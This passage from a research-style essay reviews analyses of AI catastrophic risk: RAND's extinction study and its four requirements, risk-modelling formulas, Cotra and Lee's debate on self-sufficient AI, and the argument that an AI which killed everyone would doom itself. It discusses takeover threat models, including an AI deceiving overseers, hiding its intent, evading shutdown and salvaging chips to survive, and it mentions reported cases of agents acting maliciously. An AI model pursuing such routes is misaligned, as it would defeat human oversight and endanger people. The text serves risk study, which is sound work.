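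Reducing τ means finding faster tests. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's "strongest structural commitment", and argues that a new testing method must itself be tested. That requirement limits the gain from faster tests but does not remove it. For example, a perfect agent facing nine tests of 100 units of time each would finish in 390 units instead of 900 if it first spent 300 units developing a method that takes 10 units per test. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could speed up later tests considerably and that the simulation leaves this out.

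Computer simulation is the most obvious cheaper test. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, DeBardeleben (2026) notes that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone runs an experiment. AI models are also getting better at predicting results directly. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model's error was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the smallest error that random variation allows.

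Ruling out bad ideas only raises p, so Luuk's ceiling already includes that benefit. To get past the ceiling, a system would also have to skip the final confirmation and rely on its prediction. That is risky where the simulation is based on little data, and DeBardeleben stresses that simulations depend on measurements of the real world. A system that tolerated failure might still take the risk.

An agent can make up for a lack of intelligence by running enough tests in parallel. With r = 0.1, an agent with b = 0.1 has a 19% chance of success on each test. If it can run ten independent tests at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%, which is nearly the 91% that the agent with b = 0.9 achieves with one test. But the laboratories needed for this cost money and require staff and permits, so Luuk counts large-scale parallel testing as a form of control.

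Parallel tests help much less when each step depends on the one before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about tasks that can only partly run in parallel. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N workers divide the rest, the speed-up is

1 / [s + (1 − s)/N]

If 10% of scientific work is a sequence of insights that build on each other, ten workers can do the whole about 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred can do it about 9.2 times as fast, and no number can do it more than 10 times as fast. The 10% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a huge population of AI researchers might speed up science much less than its size suggests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI matched the total research effort of human scientists, its effort could grow at least 25-fold each year. Most of that growth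 would be wasted if the AI researchers were all waiting for the same experiment.

A tenfold speed-up would still fit a century of progress into ten years. That is far slower than the days or weeks in the scenarios Luuk set out to refute, but most governments would struggle to adapt to it. The argument from slow experiments makes a sudden takeover through new physical technology less likely, but it gives much less reassurance about the following decade.

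### Purely digital harm

Luuk accepts that the argument is weak where everything happens inside computers. An AI can test an attack on a piece of software thousands of times without waiting for anything physical. AI can already do this kind of work quickly in mathematics. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 released 722 manuscripts based on its results, with an average result taking the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A theorem gives nobody physical power until somebody builds something with it, as Luuk notes, but a working attack on a bank or a power company needs no such step.

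The paper's examples of harm at digital speed are automated money transfers and changes to cloud computing systems made with stolen passwords. It proposes to "put physics in the loop" by requiring a physical key, approval from several people or a compulsory delay before the most consequential actions. Luuk admits that this fails if an AI gets around the safeguards and acts before anyone can respond. Companies also have a commercial reason to remove approvals that slow their products down.

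Restricting an AI's control would be futile if every complex system contained a flaw that led to its most important controls and a superintelligence could always find it. The only protection left would be to make sure that the AI does not want to do harm. Luuk thinks superintelligence alone would not make restricting control futile, because the AI would have to find the flaw, gain the access to exploit it and act before defenders noticed. Whether it could do so depends on the particular system.

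Luuk lists other potentially important factors that the simulation leaves out: races between competing developers, new inventions made by combining earlier ones, work that mixes reasoning with experiment, and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. The simulation also represents intelligence as a single number, so an agent can't learn from one test which others are likely to succeed. The paper describes the simulation as an illustration of what follows from the competence circuit, not an empirical model of real AI systems.

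### Frameworks without a fixed formula

Sienicki and Sienicki cover similar ground but decline to choose a formula. They write a system's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for the authority people have delegated to the system, k for its coordination with other systems, and η (eta) for the surrounding institutions and safeguards. F means only that power depends on these things in some way. The function doesn't require every factor to be present, or assume that more of one always means more risk. Extra resources, for instance, might go into better monitoring.

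Luuk's single score for control combines much of what r, d and a represent separately, but the distinction affects how to restrict a program. A warehouse program may have a large budget but no authority to spend it without a signature, while a hospital program may have authority over treatment but no money. They therefore need different rules, one about signatures and the other about treatment.

Sienicki and Sienicki also explain that they avoid multiplying factors because a single zero would make the whole product zero, a strong claim that needs its own justification. In the competence circuit, a system with no control has no impact, however intelligent it is. Luuk avoids the most obvious counterexample by counting communication as a form of control, so an AI that can only write text still scores above zero. But readers may act on that text in ways that go far beyond what the AI is permitted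 to do, and the formula doesn't account for their power.

Because of this caution, F can't be calculated or proved wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring narrower quantities instead: the chance of detecting a specified dangerous behaviour in time, the chance of stopping it once detected, and the chance of recovering from a specified disruption. Suppose the first is 90% and the second is 80%. Operators would then detect and stop the behaviour 72% of the time. If society recovered from half of the remaining cases, 14% would end in lasting damage. These figures are invented, but exercises could produce real estimates for a particular robot fleet or power grid. Those estimates might not hold for a more capable system or a much larger disaster.

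Pathway diagrams are another alternative to a general formula. Chin draws one for each of six catastrophic risks, running from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for designing organisms, the event is someone using it to make and release a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. The diagram helps planners see where to intervene, by limiting the tool or preparing for a pandemic.

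It also reveals missing steps in arguments about AI risk. Arguments for a sudden AI takeover rarely explain how it would physically happen, so Chin had to borrow the pathway from a work of fiction in which an AI creates biological weapons and builds drones. Chin also describes every risk along seven dimensions, including intent, the number of agents involved and whether the harm spreads to third parties. None records the force, number or range of the machines an AI controls, so a harmless chatbot and an AI driving a 300-tonne truck could have the same profile. The diagrams don't include probabilities or severity, so they can't show which pathway deserves the most attention.

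Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add the numbers. For cyberattacks, they estimate the expected harm in a year roughly as

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each attempt an attack four times a year. The attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%, and each successful attack causes $2 million of damage. The chance that all three steps succeed is 10%, so the expected harm is 200 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $40 million a year. If AI raised the success rate of the second step from 40% to 80%, the expected harm would double.

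This method accounts for physical capability through the damage per success, which depends largely on the machines an attacker reaches. Taking over a fleet of vacuum cleaners might require the same skill and number of attempts as taking over a fleet of trucks, and the difference in harm would appear almost entirely in the damage per success. A modest system could therefore have a high score without any change to the formula.

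Numbers for these models are hard to find. Murray and colleagues, who have tested their method mainly on cyberattacks, rely on structured expert estimates because there is little data on harm that AI has caused. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative and that there is no agreement on the best structure for a model. Capability tests are a poor substitute for data on harm because they show that an AI has an ability but not how likely that ability is to hurt anyone.

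The steps in a pathway also affect one another. A model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and multiplying the quantities as if they were independent can give a badly wrong answer. Bayesian networks can represent these connections by linking each event to the events that influence it. But Jackson and colleagues note that these networks need extensions to contain a feedback loop, so a standard one cannot directly represent an AI that uses each gain in control to obtain more.

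## RAND's test of whether AI could cause extinction

Estimates of how likely AI is to kill everyone range from near zero to near certainty, and there are no past cases to check them against. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND asked whether an AI trying to kill every human would be physically able to do it, rather than how likely that outcome was.

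Michael Vermeer described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The researchers were a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, and they began as sceptics. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill people. They counted a disaster as extinction only if it left no one alive, even if it destroyed society.

### A hypothesis to refute

The three RAND researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". People seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for any tool an AI might obtain to kill them all. The researchers then tried to disprove this hypothesis using scenarios of nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

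One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but ruling out scenarios could never confirm it, because an AI might use a method that nobody examined. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis even harder to refute, because a plausible but unproven scenario is not enough.

Critics objected that the report examined only three methods. They saw no reason why a future AI would limit itself to those, and distrusted any attempt to predict the choices of something far more intelligent than humans. But an unfamiliar method would still have to reach everybody, and most of the RAND team's doubts are about reach, so they also apply to many methods the report didn't examine. Those doubts apply much less to something that spreads and multiplies without help, such as a free-living replicator, if anyone could build one.

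*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reverses RAND's starting assumption. Its decision-maker assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways people might be saved, so somebody has to supply a reason to expect survival. RAND's method instead requires a complete route to extinction before the threat counts. With so little evidence, the starting assumption can easily determine the answer, so the physical details that the RAND team worked out are probably more useful than its verdict on the hypothesis.

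### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The RAND team expected some people to survive even if an AI somehow launched every warhead. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit everyone. Fires in the most fuel-rich areas on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

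If an attacker spread 12,000 warheads evenly across the world's land outside Antarctica, about 135 million square kilometres, each would have to kill everyone in an area of about 11,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Jamaica. A real attacker would aim at cities and could kill an enormous number of people with far fewer weapons, but would miss everyone who lives far from a target. Even the estimate of more than five billion deaths from a large war between the United States and Russia leaves up to about three billion people alive.

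RAND's report considers three ways AI might lead to nuclear use, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or AI might gain control without permission. RAND's authors found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

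That verdict depends more on the size of the arsenals than on the security of the launch systems. Greater intelligence would not directly change it, because an AI that took over every launch system in the world would still have only the existing warheads. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, said at an earlier panel that extinction would take "more and bigger bombs", but that a country could apparently build such an arsenal if it really wanted to (The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*).

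### Disease

The RAND team considered disease a plausible extinction threat. A disease can spread from person to person without further action by an attacker, but one that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

If a disease reaches a share e of a population N and kills a share f of the people it reaches, the number of survivors is

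S = N × (1 − e × f)

With a population of eight billion, the formula gives:

| Share of people reached | Share of those who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 80 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 100% | 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.9% | 100% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 100% | 800,000 |

Whether a disease could cause extinction depends as much on the share of people it infects as on the share of those it kills. A disease that killed everyone it infected would still leave 800,000 people alive if one person in 10,000 avoided infection.

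Those two groups of 800,000 would have very different prospects. If the disease reached everyone and one person in 10,000 survived, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, who might never find anyone else. If the disease missed whole islands or remote valleys, the survivors would still have their families, neighbours and farms. Isolated communities are therefore the more serious obstacle to extinction, and the RAND team reached much the same view. It judged that an engineered disease could probably spread worldwide and kill nearly everyone it infected, but that communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. An AI would have to reach those communities as well, or kill them in some other way.

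Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, told the panel that AI could close the knowledge gap that has held back people who want to use biological weapons. That would make a catastrophic pandemic more likely. Extinction would also require transport and machinery to reach isolated people, such as those on an island that has closed its harbour. According to RAND's report, an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to do this. But human helpers would be dying along with everyone else, and general-purpose models are still poor at handling objects with robot hands.

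The authors could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, and they could not rule it out.

### Extreme heating

The RAND team did not think ordinary climate change was an extinction threat, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people.

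This scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The Sociable quotes the authors as calling it "a true extinction threat" but adding that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". Because the hypothesis was about AI, the scenario did not refute it on a strict reading.

The scenario that looked most clearly capable of killing everyone also depends heavily on physical capability. It requires producing chemicals on an enormous scale until there is enough gas to do the damage, without international monitors noticing. An AI might help to organise the factories and conceal their purpose, but it would have to obtain the factories first, and even a brilliant plan would not reduce the amount of gas required.

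### Survivors after a collapse

An attacker could also use several methods together. The report accepts that this would raise the chance of extinction, since no single method would have to kill everyone. It also points out that a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so people might die out even though enough had survived to recover.

This makes the figure of 800,000 less reassuring than it sounds. It is also in tension with the claim that an AI would have to keep operating after the collapse to cause extinction. If a drought or an ordinary epidemic could kill the last survivors a century later, the AI could have stopped working long before. But it could not count on that happening, and an AI determined to cause extinction would presumably keep operating to make sure.

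### The four requirements and modest systems

From the three scenarios, the RAND team drew up four things that an AI would need:

- the aim of causing human extinction;
- control of the key cyber-physical systems behind the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not find out in time;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

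Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI that didn't meet all four requirements would fail. How likely an AI is to meet all four depends on whether the requirements tend to be met together. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 20% chance of being met. If the four are independent, the chance of all of them is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If one advance in AI would bring all four at once, the chance is 20%. The truth probably lies between these extremes, because an AI that is good at planning may well be good at deception too, but neither skill provides physical infrastructure such as a power station.

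Control of physical systems is the easiest requirement for a modest AI to meet, because people can connect it to the machinery. A software update might be enough, as RAND later warned about civilian robots.

People can also give a modest system a sort of aim, such as Turchin's find-and-kill loop for a robotic army. But a system following a fixed rule can't detect when the rule has stopped working. If the last survivors were living underground, the machines would keep searching the surface. A person could keep changing the instructions, but that person would then be doing the planning and would have to stay alive to do it.

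Deception is much harder for a modest system. It can mislead people for a few minutes, as the NORAD displays did, but it cannot plan to mislead them because it has no model of what they believe. Human conspirators could do the lying, but they would need many helpers to run factories or transport. They would have to deceive most of those helpers about a project that would kill the helpers too.

Operating without human maintainers may be the hardest requirement. A simple machine can run untended for years, but it cannot repair a fleet or keep a power grid going. The RAND authors expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", and preventing that would take an industry run by machines.

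A modest system could thus meet one requirement by itself and perhaps three with the help of a capable and suicidal group of people. The RAND scenarios do not cover self-copying organisms such as mirror bacteria, which might kill on a vast scale without having an aim, controlling machinery or being able to deceive. AI might help somebody create such an organism but would have no further part in the process. The four requirements describe an attack that an AI has to manage from start to finish, and they may not apply to a process that continues unaided.

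### Whether extinction could happen by accident

According to Vermeer, none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. Each would take sustained effort to overcome obstacles, and he and his coauthors did not think human extinction was plausible unless someone deliberately tried to cause it.

This finding nearly rules out simple systems causing extinction on their own. A system with no aims of its own does harm only when somebody uses it to do harm or when it malfunctions. If a malfunction can't cause extinction, only deliberate use is left, and in that case the user supplies the aim. The finding doesn't rule out lesser disasters. In 1980 a faulty chip sent American bomber crews to their aircraft, and if a similar fault started a nuclear war, it could kill billions of people without anyone having intended it.

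RAND found that an AI would not kill everyone without trying to, but that does not mean somebody must have built the AI for that purpose. Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities "perhaps even unintentionally". The AI's attack would then be deliberate, even though its developers had not meant to create an AI capable of it.

The finding also leaves out extinction as a side effect. Bostrom's theorem-proving AI would kill people only because it had other uses for what they need. It would cause extinction without meeting RAND's first requirement, that the AI aim at extinction. RAND required this aim in the heating scenario because it argued that nobody could release that much gas unintentionally, since the work would have to be hidden from human observers. That reasoning holds as long as the observers can intervene. An AI that had already taken control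 could heat the planet as a by-product of its industry without needing to hide anything.

Side effects on this scale are still beyond a modest system, because it would need enough control to override everyone who objected.

### Loss of control before extinction

Critics attacked RAND's whole approach of calculating how hard it is to kill everyone. They argued that an AI would not have to do this to win, because it could take control first and decide what to do with people afterwards. Their example was the Netherlands in 1940, a country of nine million that surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population.

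The example does show that conquest can involve far fewer deaths than extermination. But the German army had already invaded, and afterwards the occupiers relied on soldiers, officials and police to run the country. An AI would need machines or human collaborators to do the same work. The Dutch also surrendered expecting that most of them would live. People who knew that an AI intended to kill them all would have no reason to give up, so it would have to hide that intention until they could no longer resist.

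If an AI did gain secure control, however, several of the RAND requirements would become easier to meet. It would already command the physical systems and would have less need to deceive anyone. It could keep people alive to do maintenance for decades while it built machines to replace them, and slow methods of killing would become practical.

The report's defenders reasonably answer that RAND chose a narrow question about physical means and never offered the result as reassurance about nuclear war or loss of control. An AI that ruled the world would also begin with the same arsenal that RAND found too small to cause extinction. But it would then have time to build a larger one, as Geist says a determined country could.

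Anyone who argues that loss of control comes first also has to explain how an AI would get control and keep it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems, and resisting shutdown. That judgement could soon be out of date, and Axios notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. But nearly all of the abilities listed are cognitive, so the loss-of-control criticism strengthens the case for worrying about highly capable AI and gives very little reason to worry more about modest systems.

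### How much depends on choosing extinction

Published estimates of the chance of "doom" do not all refer to extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10 to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, which may be much less severe than extinction. The forecasts of extinction by 2100 that Vermeer mentions were often between 0 and 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer whose own figure is 10 to 20%, says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

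RAND's result does not refute Hubinger, because it does not include a probability. It does mean that anyone with a high estimate for extinction specifically, rather than one that covers collapse or loss of control, should be able to explain how the isolated communities would die.

Using extinction as the endpoint, rather than a lesser catastrophe, affects the three scenarios unequally. The conclusion about nuclear weapons depends entirely on this choice, because a nuclear war that didn't cause extinction would still be the worst catastrophe in history. The choice also matters a good deal for disease, because a pandemic could kill billions without reaching the last isolated communities, which are the main obstacle to extinction. It matters least for extreme heating, the one threat that looked physically capable of killing everyone.

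An AI system would also have to meet fewer requirements to cause mass death than to cause extinction. It would not have to outlast its maintainers, because the harm could be complete within hours or weeks. It would not always need an aim, since a malfunction might be enough, and it might not need to deceive anybody if people had connected it to the weapons. It would always need a physical means of doing the harm, but this is the requirement a modest system can most easily meet.

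Testing only for extinction leaves out other dangers. Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND policy researcher, told the earlier panel that AI might be "a slow-moving catastrophe" that wears away the institutions people need for meaningful lives. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, distinguishes decisive risks, in which a sudden event destroys humanity, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. All three RAND scenarios involve decisive risks. An AI system with modest capabilities could contribute to an accumulative catastrophe by being unreliable in enough places at once.

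Vermeer, who doubts that AI could easily kill everyone, also doubts that governments could easily stop an AI that was doing serious harm. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, November 2025) considers an AI that has spread around the world and poses a catastrophic threat to human well-being or the continuity of government, a lower threshold than extinction. The possible responses are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer found existing tools unlikely to be reliable.

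### The argument over halting AI

Vermeer opposes halting AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about AI's likely benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, even extinction. The study alone does not support this conclusion. Weighing the benefits against extinction requires at least a rough probability of extinction, which the team deliberately did not estimate. A temporary halt might also delay most of the benefits without losing them.

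*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), published in the same month as the RAND report, reached almost the opposite position. It calls the likelihood that the default course of AI development will lead to extinction "unacceptably high", and favours building the capability to halt dangerous AI activities through international agreements. Of the futures it compares, it finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophic harm in all but the one with an off switch and a halt. Catastrophic harm is a lower threshold than extinction, so part of the disagreement with RAND comes from applying a different test.

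Vermeer instead recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful heat-trapping chemicals, better surveillance for pandemics, and research on AI safety. The two sides could agree on much of this. The first two measures would reduce the means of mass killing available to governments, terrorist groups and AIs of any level of intelligence. Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had similarly practical priorities, including rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks and a response plan written before the crisis began.

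## AI populations that could survive without humans

RAND's fourth requirement was that an AI could keep operating without its human maintainers. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra proposed a more demanding version as a milestone to forecast. She thought the term "artificial general intelligence" had become too vague to argue about, and wanted a milestone that people would notice if it arrived.

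Self-sufficient AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Cotra's definition, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, requires their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry to be in place already. A model that could run a power station with robots does not qualify if people still run all the power stations.

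### What self-sufficiency takes

Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to repair and eventually replace the power equipment, buildings and chips. People do this work now, and the grid depends on them. IEEE Spectrum's *Powering Through the Pandemic* recounts that in 2020 grid operators feared for their generating plants, substations and lines. This equipment might have failed if large numbers of essential workers had fallen ill, even though COVID-19 posed no immediate threat of damage to it.

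Making copies would be easy at first. The AIs could compress themselves into smaller models or write more efficient code, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build data centers and new power sources. They would also have to make the parts for all the machines involved, which is the closure problem that NASA's lunar factory faced.

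Growth over many years would be even harder. The AIs would have to find new materials and energy as the old supplies ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps protect themselves against geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what people know today.

Even so, she thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of her essay and more likely than not within ten. An older assessment, Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), was far more cautious. Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that such AIs would need, from self-repair to spare parts, and had language models rate the difficulty of each. The ratings suggested that full independence could take more than a century, though human help would shorten this a great deal. These ratings reflect what the models had absorbed from their training text, so they are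 weak evidence of how long independence would take.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages in the automation of an industry. At adequacy, AIs can produce at least some output without any people. At parity, removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner can only slow a computer down.

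Take a farm that produces 1,000 tonnes of grain a year with people and machines working together. The figures are invented.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without machines |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 tonnes | 80 tonnes |
| Adequacy | 10 tonnes | 80 tonnes |
| Parity | 300 tonnes | 80 tonnes |
| Supremacy | 1,050 tonnes | 80 tonnes |

Machinery now accounts for most of the harvest, but it has not reached adequacy, the ability to keep operating without people, because the tractors would sit idle if nobody came to work. High productivity is therefore weak evidence of how long an industry could run without people.

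Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants. She thought AI research was close to adequacy and might already have reached it. Parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need, and automating production would then mostly require building enough robots and putting AIs in charge of them.

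Evidence on the research stage is mixed. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions from papers that were not yet public. It handled the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both of its write-ups as unoriginal. Newer models have since surpassed Opus 4.8, and adequacy requires only some progress, which is much less than a good conference paper requires.

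Adequacy in production comes close to self-sufficiency but does not guarantee growth, because chips wear out. If factories make P chips a year and each lasts L years, the number in use settles at

N = P × L

AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, lasts about five to seven years. Automated factories that could make only 100,000 chips a year would therefore sustain about 600,000 working chips. If people had left ten million chips running, the AI population would shrink for years before it levelled off. It would survive, but it would meet Cotra's definition only if it could also expand the factories.

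### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated the forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, still gives it better than even odds within ten years.

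Lee's main evidence is how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Ten years ago, the driverless car company Waymo had software that handled 99% of cases, and nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

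Lee and Cotra disagree most concretely about robot hands. Lee thinks no current robot comes near the human hand, with its many touch sensors and its ability to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that the robots' software is the bigger limit. Clark reports a result that favours Cotra's view. In August 2025, Anthropic's model could not get a four-legged robot through a set of tasks by itself, and people working with the model took 181 minutes. By May 2026, a newer model completed all but one of the tasks by itself in under ten minutes, though Anthropic had made no special effort to improve the model's robotics skills. But that robot had no fingers, and grasping was the main weakness when newer models controlled a simulated humanoid. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

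Repair may matter more than dexterity. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoids this year, roughly the rate that Cotra mentions, and that output doubles every year:

| Year | Made that year | Total ever made | Working at once if each lasts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
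| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 190 |
| 5 | 160,000 | 310,000 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 5.1 million | 10.2 million | 98,000 |
| 14 | 82 million | 164 million | 1.6 million |

After ten years, there would be ten million robots if they never wore out, but fewer than 100,000 if each lasted a week. A forecast based only on sales could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The table also suggests that Cotra and Lee are closer on scaling than their forecasts imply. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, and annual doubling passes 100 million in the fourteenth year. They disagree about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of the trend. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* warns against reading much into current growth, because doubling is easy when the numbers are tiny and because most buyers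 want the robots for research or marketing. It still counts the growth as some evidence, since humanoids are scaling up faster than many products did at the same stage.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also doubts that the AIs would know enough. He imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things about particular machines that aren't in any manual.

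Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on that knowledge, because chip factories cannot keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. She adds that AIs may also learn well enough to work out the missing details by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Lee is less sure that automation would be profitable. He suspects that factories have already automated their routine tasks and keep the remaining staff for when something breaks.

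Clark describes a software test, MirrorCode, that offers some support for Cotra's second answer. AI models had to rebuild programs by running them and watching what they did, without seeing the source code. At least one attempt was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs. Clark speculates that AIs might reconstruct much of industry in the same way. The method would take much longer in a chip factory, however, because lithography machines are slow and expensive and a wrong setting can damage them, whereas a program gives results at once and isn't damaged by mistakes.

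The supply chain also extends far beyond chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked who would automate production of the thousands of obscure components earlier in the chain, where profits are smaller. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on most of these jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from one broad training process. Lee thinks specialised machines will usually be cheaper. They might do 95 to 99% of each job, with a person to load, unload or repair them. Such an economy could be highly productive but still stop within weeks if the people disappeared.

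The AIs might also do without robots. Cotra can imagine very intelligent systems directing laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but thinks it might take decades. Such machines would face the same limits on heat, energy and materials that Freitas calculated for microscopic replicators.

### How many people AI depends on today

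Cotra guesses that sustaining the present AI population takes tens of millions of people. Nobody has counted them, and she would like someone to go through the whole production chain, record which steps people do, and track the total as it falls. One difficulty is deciding where to stop counting. A technician at a chip factory clearly counts, but it is less clear whether to include the people who provide the technician's food, medical care and transport.

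The number of people required matters because an AI system that needs only a few may find them. An AI hostile to humanity that needed ten million people would need the cooperation of something like a whole country, but Cotra points out that if it needed only a thousand, a small group of defectors or prisoners might be enough. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes those people would refuse. He doubts that thousands would be enough, because essential jobs are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, for example, somebody has to be at that mine.

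Other researchers also expect AI's dependence on humans to shrink gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes machine industry on Mars that would at first rely on shipments from Earth, then need fewer of them as it became able to make more of its own parts. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* proposes a warning sign, the first fully automated data centre that can run without a global supply chain. Cotra would track progress in robot hands and the production of humanoid robots, and Lee would also track the cost of repairs.

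### The self-destruction argument

Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI might look like everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an AI Impacts post about transformative AI (TAI), replies that such an AI would probably not survive either. Power plants would stop without their operators, and chips would wear out with nobody to replace them. Each step in making new chips depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, and rivals have found their expertise hard to copy.

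One objection is that a brilliant AI could work out how to do all this itself. AI Impacts accepts that it might, but replies that the AI could not be confident in its skills without testing them, and that relying on untested skills would be a huge risk. The AI could test them first, but people would notice it practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would detect it lying about its intentions. This reply has weakened because companies want AI to run chip factories and power plants, which would let an AI get all the practice it needed by doing its job.

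The AI could also force or persuade skilled people to work for it until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult, because the AI would need many people spread across many countries. But these people already do the work for wages, so an AI that controlled their employers might only have to keep paying them.

The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that the usual argument for why an AI would kill everyone assumes it has long-term goals, which would give it a reason to survive. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize resources or kill anybody. AI Impacts concedes that some people commit murder and then suicide, and that an AI might do something similar.

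One reader complained that the post misses obvious ways to make these problems easier because it never takes the perspective of an AI that wants to solve them. One such way is to salvage the enormous numbers of chips, batteries and solar panels that a dead civilisation would leave behind. Suppose an AI needed only 1,000 chips at a time, could collect a million, and got six years of use from each. The supply would last 6,000 years, or 600 years if nine tenths of the chips spoiled in storage. A small AI with its own solar panels and a few robots that could repair one another might have centuries to learn to make chips.

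That example assumes robots much more capable than today's and an AI that can run on very little computing power. If both existed, an AI that killed everyone would lose most of its copies but could still survive. For an AI that depends on the public grid and has no robots, the self-destruction argument still looks sound.

### Which systems dependence deters

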